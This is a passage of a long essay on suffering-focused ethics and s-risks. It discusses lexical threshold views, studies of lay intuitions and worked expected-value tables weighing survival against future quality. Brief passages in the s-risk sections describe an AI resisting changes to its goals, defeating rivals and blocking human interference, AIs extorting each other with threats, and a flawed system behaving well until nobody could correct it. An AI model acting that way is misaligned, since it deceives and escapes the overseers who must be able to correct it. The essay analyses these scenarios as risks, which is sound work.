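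A total utilitarian accepts the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who rejects it can deny that enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, by holding that the best human lives contain something, such as autonomy or meaning, that no amount of minor badness can cancel. This affects how we weigh the lives of wild animals. Most die soon after birth or hatching, and their brief lives may be slightly bad. If enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, these lives may already make the world bad on balance. If not, an optimist can say that the best human lives outweigh all of them.

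Mogensen's paper is useful to critics of suffering-focused ethics because it shows what they must reject to disagree. Total utilitarians can easily reject a premise, but others who find the lexical conclusion absurd may discover that they accept all the premises.

### The sequence argument

Lexical threshold views also face an argument from small steps. Ord imagines a long series of intensities, each barely distinguishable from the next, running from a million people in extreme agony down to a million with a pinprick each. If a million people suffering at any level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering one level down, then the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinpricks. With a hundred steps, each at most doubling the badness, it would be at most 2^100 times as bad, or about 10^30. A similar series leads from a million people with a pinprick each to one person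 with a pinprick.

People who hold a threshold view agree that happiness can outweigh a pinprick. If one happy year is enough, then some finite multiple of its value must outweigh the million people in agony, and enough happiness will reach that multiple unless the value of happiness has a ceiling. But they also hold that no amount of happiness could outweigh that agony, so they have to find a break in the series from pinpricks to agony. Either slightly more intense suffering is at some point infinitely worse, or one more pinprick is, or the value of happiness has a ceiling. Ord finds all three very unintuitive.

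Knutsson and Vinding deny that a lexical view requires any of this. Someone who holds such a view need only say that certain suffering is worse than any amount of certain other things. Calling it "infinitely worse" is an extra claim. Vinding adds, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique, that Ord assumes we can represent all value by real numbers that add up, which a lexical view denies.

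They are right about Ord's wording, but we can restate the argument without the numbers. For any level of suffering, we can ask whether enough people suffering at the level just below could be at least as bad as one person suffering at that level. If the answer is yes at every level, and "at least as bad" is transitive, then enough pinpricks are at least as bad as agony. To reject this conclusion, someone who holds a lexical view has to answer no at some level, and so has to say that one person's pain at that level is worse than slightly milder pain in any number of people.

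Knutsson replies that the boundary may be vague, just as we distinguish bald people from people with hair without believing that one particular hair makes the difference. Vagueness explains why nobody can point to the step where the answer changes. It is less clear that vagueness removes the oddity, since anyone who holds the view must still deny that the answer is yes at every step. Some philosophers Knutsson cites say instead that neighbouring levels can be impossible to rank, which blocks the chain but leaves many comparisons open.

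Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, objects to critics who place the break at a precise stimulus, such as the temperature of a scorching object. Vinding argues that what matters is how the experience feels, which a small rise in temperature might change greatly. This is a fair answer to those critics, but it doesn't answer Ord, who defines his steps by the intensity of the suffering itself.

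Knutsson also defends a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all possible happiness were worth at most a million units, it could outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never two million. This view is consistent and needs no sharp break between similar pains. But if pinpricks add up without limit while happiness does not, enough pinpricks would outweigh all the happiness there could ever be. The value of creating another happy person would also depend on how much happiness already existed elsewhere, so judging it would again require knowing how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

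Lexical views face a separate difficulty when outcomes are uncertain, which Mogensen credits to the philosopher Michael Huemer. Almost anything we do carries some tiny chance of leading to extreme suffering, which on these views no amount of happiness could outweigh. If happiness also couldn't outweigh a one-in-a-trillion chance of such suffering, tiny probabilities of torment would settle nearly every decision. A proponent who says it could needs a principle for when a risk is small enough to trade against happiness. Philosophers have proposed such principles, but a writer who attributes a lexical view to someone should not assume that the person has adopted one.

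### Ord's other objections

Ord argues against the stricter views by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent to this loss. Ord then imagines that one inhabitant of the utopia is about to prick her thumb on a rose thorn. A strict lexical negative utilitarian would say we should reduce everyone's happiness to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick.

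Vinding thinks the choice seems callous in large part because it is described in terms of threats and losses. He asks us to imagine that no world exists yet and to choose between creating a blissful one and creating one whose people are perfectly untroubled, crave nothing and don't miss the bliss. Choosing the untroubled world then seems far less callous. But many people will still think the blissful world is at least slightly better when nobody suffers in either, and an absolute negative utilitarian has to deny even that. Anyone who wants bliss to count only when suffering is equal can retreat to the strict lexical view and defend the harder case of the thorn, because only the world with the thorn contains anyone who suffers.

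Ord objects that giving suffering extra weight, the mildest of these views, may be incoherent. To say that a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, we need to know what the units are. If we measure both by moral importance, a unit of each counts the same, so the weight w is always 1. The only other option Ord sees is to measure them by how much they add to or take from a person's well-being. But then the view can recommend what is worse for everyone. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each person would be better off by 5 units, yet with w = 10 the trade is worth 10 − 50 = −40, so on this view we ought to prevent it.

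Knutsson and Vinding answer that we could measure happiness and suffering by how intense they feel. In Knutsson's example, the unit for both is the smallest difference a person can notice. One can then say that a unit of suffering is worse for a person than a unit of happiness is good for them, and that it also matters more morally. On that scale, trading 5 for 10 is bad for the people who do it, so preventing the trade does not make them worse off.

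The reply removes the contradiction, but anyone who uses it has to say that people who knowingly accept such trades are mistaken about their own good. Vinding points out that classical utilitarians are in the same position when someone refuses to endure intense pain for a reward that the utilitarians consider ample. Both sides therefore need to explain when a person's own choice determines the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Knutsson doubts that happiness and suffering can be measured on a common scale, and says that a lexical view doesn't need one. A value of w has no definite meaning unless the person who states it also says what it multiplies.

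Everyday choices provide less evidence than Ord supposes. He mentions going to the gym and running for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson replies that a healthy person at the gym is probably not suffering, and that exercise prevents worse pain later. For a cleaner case, he imagines someone who agrees to be made ill in a medical trial so that she can buy champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. A negative utilitarian would call that unwise, and many people would agree.

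Ord also objects that many negative utilitarians must think an early death benefits the person who dies, other things being equal, and would have to welcome a health service that saved few lives. Knutsson answers that the death would at most be less bad than the alternative, and that someone who counts thwarted plans and preferences as bad need not accept even that. He also does not see how running Sweden's hospitals like North Korea's would reduce suffering. A later section discusses at greater length the related charge that the view favours destroying the world.

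### How lay people weigh happiness and suffering

These arguments rely heavily on intuitions, nearly all of them from philosophers. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and a fourth author, 2022) reports nine experiments on other people's intuitions, with 5,776 participants in total.

The first experiment divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. They said what percentage of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. The other group answered the same question about the share of happy time within each person's life, and their average was 75%. The similarity of these answers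 is a problem for the argument from compensation, which implies that trades between people should seem much harder to justify than trades within one life.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case even someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would ask for more happy people. The second experiment, with 356 Americans, therefore used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best imaginable bliss), with −1 and +1 standing for very mild states. Each participant saw one of four combinations. The last two columns are calculations from that scale, with "extremely" taken as 100 and "mildly" as 1.

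| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required if w = 1 | w implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | Just over 50% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | Just over 50% | 1.8 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | About 1% | About 160 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | About 99% | About 0.05 |

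Caviola and colleagues conclude that people want more happiness than suffering and respond to the intensity of each. The first two rows fit that conclusion. The higher figure for the extreme case also fits Vinding's idea of a weight that rises with intensity, though the difference between those rows was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two rows are harder to interpret. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy ones were in the worst state imaginable, participants asked for less happiness than a symmetric utilitarian would. No single w comes close to fitting all four averages. Participants seem mostly to have counted the happy and unhappy people, with some adjustment for intensity.

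The wording of the question may also have produced part of the result. David Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, reports two evaluations that his organisation commissioned. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suggests reversing the question to ask what percentage of people would have to be unhappy to make the world negative overall. If people again said about 75%, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and requiring a clear majority before calling a world either good or bad. The other, anonymous evaluator objects that an average of very different moral views may not match anyone's view. We can't tell from the average of 76%, for instance, how many participants would have refused any world with a tortured person in it.

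The answers also depend on the task. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that when the researchers asked people what ratio of happy to unhappy people they would require before pressing a button to create a new world, the average answer was roughly 100 to 1. A few very high answers can raise such an average. In other experiments, Caviola and colleagues found that people thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one, which is evidence against the asymmetry about creation. Participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, though they moved towards judging by total happiness when prompted to reflect.

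A writer can cite this study as evidence that giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness is not an eccentric view. The averages don't support a lexical view, because someone who asks for three happy people, or even a hundred, for each unhappy one would accept the test case of a billion to one. The averages also can't show which view is correct. But philosophers on either side who appeal to what everyone finds obvious need to account for them.

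### What the view does not entail

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least always a harm, to bring people into existence. Its best-known defender, David Benatar, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Ord, a critic of negative utilitarianism, notes that antinatalism is a claim about creating people and not a form of negative utilitarianism. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who counts suffering twice as heavily as happiness can welcome most births, and an absolute negative utilitarian can welcome a birth if the child is likely to prevent more suffering than she undergoes. An antinatalist can give happiness its full weight in the lives of people who already exist. In the title of a piece in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused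 Ethics* (2023), Vinding calls the supposed link between antinatalism and reducing suffering "a case of suspicious convergence".

People with suffering-focused views can still value happiness. Those who merely give suffering extra weight think happiness is good in itself. Even an absolute negative utilitarian has reason to promote friendship, music and interesting work, because they prevent loneliness and boredom and help people keep helping others. Popper wanted governments to concentrate on reducing misery and thought happiness was best left mostly to private initiative.

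Holding a moral view also doesn't commit someone to a particular forecast. Carla, in the first section, gave suffering a weight of 100 and still welcomed survival because she expected so much happiness. This is harder for holders of lexical views, since a single life of suffering beyond the threshold is enough to outweigh all the happiness, and a long future gives many chances for such a life to occur. Mogensen notes that they could still set the threshold at suffering so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever experience it.

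He also stresses that ranking outcomes does not settle what anyone ought to do. A person might think that an empty world would be better than one with a tortured child in it, and still think we have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on the balance of happiness and suffering. A writer who infers "she supports extinction" from "she holds a lexical view" attributes to her both a forecast and a theory of right action that she may not hold.

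## Showing how a surviving civilisation could contain vast suffering

Anyone who gives priority to reducing suffering still needs a factual argument to conclude that survival is dangerous. They need to explain who would suffer, why those in charge would let it happen, and what would stop later generations from correcting it. Writers on s-risks have proposed several mechanisms, some with clear historical precedents and others that depend on technology nobody has built.

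### What counts as an s-risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines "s-risk" in an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Their 2016 wording required suffering that vastly exceeded all the suffering on Earth so far. The later wording, quoted in the first section, compares the suffering with what we should expect in the future, and *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) uses it too. The change can affect whether an event counts as an s-risk. Suppose an event would cause a thousand times as much suffering as the Earth has ever contained. It clearly qualifies under the old wording, but under the new one, someone who already expects preventable suffering a billion times as great as Earth's past total could call it insignificant, because it would add only a millionth to what they expect.

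In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) uses a third threshold, requiring that the suffering exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. He therefore treats factory farming as a precedent for an s-risk rather than an example of one.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Those responsible either don't care about the suffering or would prefer a painless method but won't make the sacrifices it would require. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends the harm. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators. If humans took wild animals to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental, because people would have caused it.

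Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three types. Nobody has observed life beyond Earth, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni takes natural s-risks somewhat more seriously in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and some might have animals but no intelligent species to help them. But a surviving humanity might one day rescue any such animals, so natural s-risks don't clearly count against survival.

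### Scale and permanence

Carl Shulman points out in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), that the Sun's output is orders of magnitude greater than the energy that goes into all living things on Earth, and exceeds the share that powers animals' nervous systems by even more. A civilisation with a population as large as those in Bostrom's estimates could contain enormous suffering even if it used only a small part of its resources in ways that caused it.

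Explaining why the suffering would last is harder. Many past abuses ended because opponents persuaded or defeated the people in charge. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI could create a "persistent state", a condition that lasts a very long time once the world enters it. An AI agent that chooses plans by how well they serve its current goals will generally resist changes to those goals, because a successor with different goals would serve the current ones badly. If such a system defeated its rivals and prevented human interference, its original goals could shape everything that came later. Distance might also make bad practices permanent, since civilisations around different stars would struggle to coordinate reform.

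Both possibilities are conjectures about technology that does not yet exist. Lock-in could also preserve good values, so it makes suffering permanent only if the values that become fixed are cruel or indifferent.

### Suffering as a by-product of production

Animal farming is the best precedent for incidental suffering. People want cheap meat, eggs and milk, and a producer who crowds animals into sheds can usually undercut one who doesn't. The animals cannot leave or vote. Most customers don't want the animals to suffer, but few will pay enough to prevent it.

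Technology made life worse for farmed chickens. Farmers once had to let the birds outside some of the time, because chickens kept entirely indoors developed vitamin D deficiencies. Once farmers could buy the vitamin cheaply, they could keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds more tightly. According to DiGiovanni, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 the annual number had reached about 70 billion.

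For something similar to become an s-risk, a future economy would need some product or service that was cheapest to make using suffering beings. The suffering would then grow with the economy, as it has with meat production. It could become permanent if those in power locked in values that gave the victims no standing. DiGiovanni also compares this with slavery, in which slaveholders mostly wanted labour rather than pain, although they used pain as punishment. Slavery shows that people can be indifferent even to beings whose capacity to suffer was never in serious doubt.

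Animal farming is strong evidence that ordinary people will tolerate a great deal of suffering that they don't want and don't see, but much weaker evidence that they always will. Meat grown from cells might become cheaper than meat from animals, and then the same pressure to cut costs that led producers to keep animals in sheds would lead them to stop.

### Mistreated digital minds

A digital mind would be a conscious being that ran on a computer. Suppose some of these minds could suffer and were useful to a company or an AI system. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the owner could run enormous numbers of them. If nobody protected these minds, and removing the suffering took effort or made the software work less well, the owner might leave it in.

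Writers on s-risks have suggested that digital workers might do the computing for an interstellar economy. Baumann notes that evolution relies on pain, which suggests that a system might learn faster from punishment and reward together than from reward alone. He also worries about entertainment, because people who enjoyed gladiator fights might have enjoyed games with conscious characters. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that simulates the evolution of life on other planets to predict what neighbours it might meet. An accurate simulation might contain countless generations of suffering animals, and removing the suffering would make it less accurate. Tomasik (2011) adds in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that rival AI systems might simulate vast numbers of possible battles to plan for a war. He also thinks that small programs inside a larger AI might resemble the processes behind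 pain in our brains closely enough for us to say that they suffer.

All this depends on whether software can suffer, and researchers in 2026 still have no agreed test for that. Global workspace theory explains consciousness by the way a system shares information among its parts, which software could in principle copy. By contrast, defenders of integrated information theory look at the physical structure of the machine and deny that a program on an ordinary digital computer could be conscious. What a chatbot says about its feelings is poor evidence either way, because its developers trained it on what humans have written about theirs. The word "punishment" can also mislead, because a training program lowering a score after an error is not enough reason to think anything hurts.

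Even if software can suffer, its makers might be able to prevent this. Some philosophers hope for minds that never feel pain and respond instead to differences between more and less happiness, or "gradients of bliss". Tomasik says in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* that he remains very confused about why animals have both pleasure and pain, so he can't say whether such minds are possible. DiGiovanni accepts that if painless minds were very easy to design, this s-risk would be unlikely by default.

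This mechanism is not a straightforward argument against preventing extinction, because a misaligned AI system might also run suffering minds after killing everyone. Tomasik thinks even a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would need scientists, experiments and robot workers.

### Threats and conflict

Suppose two powerful agents want the same resources, and only one of them cares about suffering. The other can threaten to create a great many suffering beings unless it gets the resources. If the caring agent gives in, it prevents the suffering but loses resources and shows that threats work. If it refuses, the other agent may carry out the threat to make later threats believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes this kind of extortion among its reasons for thinking the future could contain vast suffering.

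DiGiovanni argues that rational human leaders can go to war even when they see that both sides would do better to reach a deal. Each side may hide how strong it is to get better terms, or may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its promises. He thinks the same problems could arise between intelligent AI systems, even if none of them wanted anybody to suffer for its own sake.

The suffering could be extreme because the agent making the threat would choose whatever the other side most wanted to avoid. It is less obvious why the suffering would last, since continuing after the threat has been carried out uses resources and gains the agent nothing more from that opponent. The suffering would become permanent only if the agent had bound itself to go on punishing, or if the conflict never ended. Baumann adds that war strengthens hatred and the desire for revenge, which could keep the harm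 going after it no longer served a strategic purpose. Hostage-taking and the bombing of cities are precedents for harming people to put pressure on someone else, though on a far smaller scale.

### Cruel rulers and cruel systems

Few people want strangers to suffer, but rulers may not be typical. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to go with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation. DiGiovanni infers that people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually eager for power and unusually good at getting it. With advanced technology, one such ruler could harm far more people than Hitler or Stalin did. Their regimes depended on other people to carry out orders, and the worst of Stalin's terror ended when he died. If a ruler's police and successors were loyal machines, the terror would not depend on human cooperation or end with the ruler's death.

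Sadism is fairly rare, but many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when their suffering deters nobody. Because this belief appears throughout recorded history, DiGiovanni thinks it might persist. A government that shared it could inflict terrible punishments for a very long time without being unusually malevolent.

An AI system might also cause suffering deliberately because of an error in its design. Most goals that an AI could have don't refer to suffering, but a system built to reduce suffering must have it at the centre of its goals, and a single sign error could then make the system increase suffering instead. DiGiovanni calls this a "near miss". He cites a case at OpenAI in which researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. The case is good evidence that these bugs happen.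 To cause an s-risk, though, such a bug would have to survive the testing that a much more powerful system ought to receive, or the system would have to behave well until nobody could correct it.

### Wild animals on other planets

Some people want to spread life through the galaxy. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who urged humanity in *The Millennial Project* (1994) to carry life "from star to star" and called it a crime to refuse. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) describes two ways to spread living things. One is terraforming, which means making a planet such as Mars habitable and then bringing in plants and animals. The other is directed panspermia, which means scattering microbes in the hope that some reach a suitable planet and evolve. He also considers virtual worlds whose inhabitants might suffer as wild animals do.

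Most wild animals die early because their parents have far more young than can survive. DiGiovanni reasons that every planet on which animals evolved would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. The total would grow with the number of planets, and it would last because ecosystems, unlike chicken farms, continue without anyone deciding to maintain them.

There are reasons to doubt that wild animals will spread to other planets. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes, and on another planet they might never appear. Tomasik expects terraforming to take thousands of years, and human-level digital intelligence to take at most a few hundred. Digital beings wouldn't need habitable planets, so most of the practical reason for terraforming might disappear before it could be completed. Only people who valued wild nature for its own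 sake would still want to spread it.

Humans might instead go to other planets to help the animals already there, on what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that such missions would make up for the harm of settling space. We know of no animals on other planets, environmentalists might object to interfering with them, and settlers who used a star's energy for computing could create many more minds than had ever lived on its planets.

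### Reasons to expect a good future

Vivid scenarios can make a danger seem more probable than it is, so Baumann keeps his examples short. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks people are more prone to underestimate the danger, because they find it unpleasant to dwell on horrors and tend to expect what they hope for. Both biases are real, but we can't predict how the future will go from them. We need arguments about what future people will want and be able to do.

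Some effective altruists have found persuasive the optimistic argument that people are lazy more often than they are cruel, so large-scale suffering will continue only where it makes somebody's life easier. People beat mules until tractors did the work better. Machines may eventually harvest cocoa more cheaply than forced labourers, and factories may grow meat without animals. Since machines and vats of cells don't need to feel anything, the easiest method should increasingly be the painless one. Growing wealth would also help, because some people already pay extra for food they believe involved less cruelty, and no large group pays extra for food that involved more.

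The argument that technology will make cruelty unnecessary is a good answer to anyone who simply projects the growth of factory farming into the future. It works less well for products that need a conscious being. Simulating a whole mind might be the easiest way to make a convincing character in a virtual world, and a scientist who wants to study pain may need something that feels it. Technology can also make cruelty easier long before it makes it unnecessary, as cheap vitamins and antibiotics did in factory farming. The world became much richer between 1970 and 2020, but the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose about sevenfold.

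The argument also concerns how common suffering will be, not the total amount. If the share of beings who suffer terribly fell from one in ten to one in a thousand while the population grew a millionfold, ten thousand times as many would suffer terribly. Tomasik thinks it about 70% likely that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevented. He leaves happiness out of that estimate, so an optimist could accept it and still expect a very good future.

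A second argument is about who will have influence in the distant future. People who care only about their own lives spend their resources on themselves, while those who care what the world will be like in a thousand years have a reason to save, invest and gain power. This is true whether they want a universe full of happy people or one full of copies of themselves. Over time, influence should pass to people with long-term aims. This hasn't happened so far, largely because people can't pass on their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a foundation's staff gradually change its purpose. Machines that could copy values exactly would remove that obstacle. If most people's long-term aims are fairly generous, and become more alike as people think about them, the people who shape the future will mostly want it to go well.

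Critics reply that fanatics care about the distant future too. Suppose that well-meaning people with long-term aims outnumber fanatics by ten to one, but that the fanatics' numbers grow 20% faster in each generation. After thirteen generations, fanatics would outnumber them. Fanatics may not keep growing faster, since their ideas usually spread best in times of fear and upheaval. But they are more willing to seize power, while careful altruists may hesitate to do anything irreversible. Short-sighted people can also shape the distant future, because a leader who wants only to stay in office can still create institutions that outlast everybody alive. The argument about patience gives a reason to expect that future rulers will plan ahead, but whether they will be kind depends on a separate claim about what people with long-term aims want.

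In animals, the worst pain may be more intense than the greatest pleasure, because one injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing whereas one meal adds little to them. Engineers designing minds would not have to copy this imbalance. Shulman argues that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, so a joule could produce as much of one as of the other. If he is right, a civilisation that wanted to create happiness could create a great deal, and we shouldn't infer from the lives of animals that pain will always be stronger.

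Knutsson accepts that engineers could create beings that feel more pleasure and pain than humans can, but challenges Shulman's claims about their efficiency and intensity. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a more basic doubt about whether any pleasure could match the worst agony. If what we call pleasure is mainly relief from a need or desire, it can't exceed perfect contentment. Many people who have been in love or listened to music will find that hard to believe. Even if Shulman is right that happiness would take no more resources to produce than suffering, we still wouldn't know which of them future agents would choose to create, or which would arise by accident.

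The Center on Long-Term Risk grants that accidents could produce happy minds as well as suffering ones. It still expects such accidents to do more harm than good by most people's values, because people want happiness to be part of a real life and may care little about a few seconds of bliss outside one. Someone who values pleasure wherever it occurs has no reason to accept this argument.

A fourth reason for optimism is that far more agents aim at good than at harm. *trish's shortform*, a set of notes on the EA Forum, summarises a podcast interview in which MacAskill relies mainly on this asymmetry. Some people work systematically for what is good because it is good, whereas hardly anyone devotes their life to creating suffering for its own sake. This counts strongly against agential s-risks, especially those that need a sadist in charge. It counts less against incidental s-risks, because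 people can cause suffering without wanting to, as most people who eat farmed chickens do.

Good intentions could also fail because people disagree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a nearly ideal future to a small, distant island, and asks whether a ship's crew will agree on where it is and want to sail there. A crew that misses the island could still land somewhere pleasant, so the comparison gives much less support to the idea that most futures contain vast suffering than to MacAskill's view that most fall short of the best.

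### How strongly to word each claim

Writers on this subject often move from "could" to "would" without adding evidence. It helps to reserve "possible" for what no known fact rules out, "plausible" for what has a precedent or a clear incentive behind each main step, and "likely" for what is more probable than not. Under these definitions, the evidence supports the following wording.

| Mechanism | Main uncertainty | Wording the evidence supports |
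|---|---|---|
| Suffering as a by-product of production | Whether painless methods become cheaper, and whether concern extends to the victims | A fact on today's farms, and plausible on a cosmic scale |
| Mistreated digital minds | Whether software can suffer | Possible, and plausible if software can suffer |
| Threats and conflict | Whether intelligent agents would fail to reach a deal, and why the harm would continue | Possible |
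| Cruel rulers | Whether anyone could keep power permanently and over many worlds | Plausible on one planet for a long time, and possible on a cosmic scale |
| An AI that increases suffering because of an error | Whether the error would survive testing | Possible |
| Wild animals on other planets | Whether people will want to spread them | Possible, with vast suffering likely if they do |

None of these mechanisms is likely to operate on a cosmic scale unless some further condition holds. DiGiovanni thinks reducing s-risks may deserve top priority, but writes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction.

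A writer can make a stronger claim about all the mechanisms together, because only one of them has to occur. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If an s-risk could come about in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about one in a hundred thousand. The argument therefore works only if the individual probabilities aren't tiny, and nobody has measured them. The mechanisms also aren't independent. Most of them require both space settlement and some form of lock-in, so if either proved impossible, most of them would fail together. "It is plausible that some s-risk will occur" is a fair statement of the evidence, provided the writer names those two conditions.

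## Working out whether survival is good in expectation

Someone who accepts that vast suffering is plausible still has to weigh a small chance of a terrible future against a larger chance of a happy one. Whether survival is good in expectation depends on the size of each and on how heavily suffering counts. A worked example shows how these combine, using invented numbers that are not forecasts.

### An invented example

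Suppose humanity avoids early extinction and one of three futures follows. One unit of suffering is as intense and lasts as long as one unit of happiness, so the suffering weight w has a definite meaning.

| Future, given survival | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | 35% | 50 | 10 |
| Terrible | 5% | 0 | 100 |

Expected happiness = (0.60 × 100) + (0.35 × 50) + (0.05 × 0) = 77.5

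Expected suffering = (0.60 × 1) + (0.35 × 10) + (0.05 × 100) = 9.1

The value conditional on survival is the expected value of the future given that humanity does not go extinct early. If extinction is worth zero, this value is 77.5 − 9.1w, which is 68.4 at w = 1, 41.1 at w = 4 and −13.5 at w = 10. The break-even weight is 77.5 ÷ 9.1, or about 8.5. Two people who accept every number in the table will therefore disagree about whether survival is good in expectation if one sets w at 4 and the other at 10.

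The person with w = 10 thinks the future will probably be good. She gives a 60% chance to a future worth 90 on her own scale, but the other two futures bring the expected value below zero. The terrible future accounts for more than half of the expected suffering, even though its probability is only 5%.

Small changes in the chance of the worst case therefore matter a great deal. If four percentage points of probability moved from the terrible future to the mixed one, expected happiness would rise to 79.5, expected suffering would fall to 5.5, and the break-even weight would rise to about 14.5. The person with w = 10 would then value survival at 24.5, so she would have changed her mind about survival with the same weight on suffering.

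The size of the worst case matters as much as its probability. In the table, the terrible future contains as much suffering as the good future contains happiness, which is only a guess. If the terrible future contained ten times as much suffering, the break-even weight would fall to about 1.4. If it contained fifteen times as much, even someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would think survival bad in expectation. If the good future instead contained ten times as much happiness, the break-even weight would rise to about 68. The mechanisms and precedents in the previous section don't provide a way to choose between these inputs.

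No finite value of w can express a lexical view, so it has no break-even weight. If the good future held a million units of happiness, the break-even weight would rise to about 66,000, but someone with a lexical view would judge survival as before. That person has to compare amounts of the suffering that passes the threshold. If only the terrible future contains any, each extra percentage point in the probability of survival adds 0.05 units of it in expectation. This counts against survival unless extinction would also lead to such suffering or the person has a principle for ignoring very small risks.

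### Comparing survival with quality

Suppose the chance of survival is 80%. One project raises it to 81% without changing the odds among the three futures. Another leaves survival at 80% but moves one percentage point of the conditional odds from terrible to mixed, so that terrible is 4% and mixed is 36%. A third moves one point from mixed to good. The table gives the gain in overall expected value from each project.

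| Project | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more point of survival | 0.68 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| One point from terrible to mixed | 1.12 | 3.28 | 7.60 |
| One point from mixed to good | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mixed future has 50 more units of happiness than the terrible one and 90 fewer units of suffering, so moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the mixed one is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × (50 + 90w). The 0.8 is included because the improvement matters only if humanity survives. Even at w = 1, this does more good than raising survival, since replacing the terrible future with the mixed one gains 140 units, while replacing extinction with an average surviving future gains only 68.4. At the same weight, turning mixed futures into good ones does less good than raising survival. A writer who says that "improving the future" beats preventing extinction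 should therefore specify which futures would improve.

Measuring by percentage points also favours the second project. Raising survival from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the extinction risk, while cutting the risk of a terrible future from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of it. If each project instead removed a twentieth of its own risk, preventing the terrible future would gain 0.28 at w = 1, well below the 0.68 from survival. At w = 4 it would gain 0.82, still more than the survival project. Neither measure includes what the work costs or whether anyone knows how to do it, which a later section discusses.

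### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also finds more room for improvement in quality than in survival, but for a reason that has little to do with suffering. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, explain why the value of the future is approximately the product of MacAskill's two factors, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F).

The future's expected value is the chance of survival (S) times the expected value of the future if we survive (F), plus the chance of failure times the expected value of what follows failure. In Forethought's version of the text, the extinction of all life that began on Earth has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. Anything that locks in a future within 0.001 of 0 counts as a failure to survive. The second term is therefore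 close to zero, and the expected value is approximately S × F.

MacAskill's factor of 36, from an S of 80% and an F of 10%, is the gain from perfecting every surviving future divided by the gain from making survival certain:

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S) = 0.72 ÷ 0.02 = 36

This ratio also holds for equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls, which is the comparison MacAskill and Trammell prefer, but one percentage point of F is worth only eight times as much as one percentage point of S. They consider a wide range of inputs reasonable. The ratio is 1.9 with S at 65% and F at 50%, and 9,801 with S at 99% and F at 1%. They settle on a ratio on the order of 100.

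In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction. They acknowledge that some reasonable moral views don't allow such comparisons. Someone with a lexical view couldn't place a future on this scale if they thought it contained enough extreme suffering.

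MacAskill's factor of 36 does not require anybody to suffer, so citing it as evidence about the danger of vast suffering is a misreading. A future could be worth 10% because it was small, or because its inhabitants were happy but missed the things that matter most. In the invented example, if the good future is also the best feasible one, F is 69% at w = 1 and the ratio is only 1.8. At w = 4, F is 43% and the ratio is 5.3. MacAskill gets a much larger ratio because he believes the best feasible future is far better than futures most people would call wonderful.

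### If flourishing is negative

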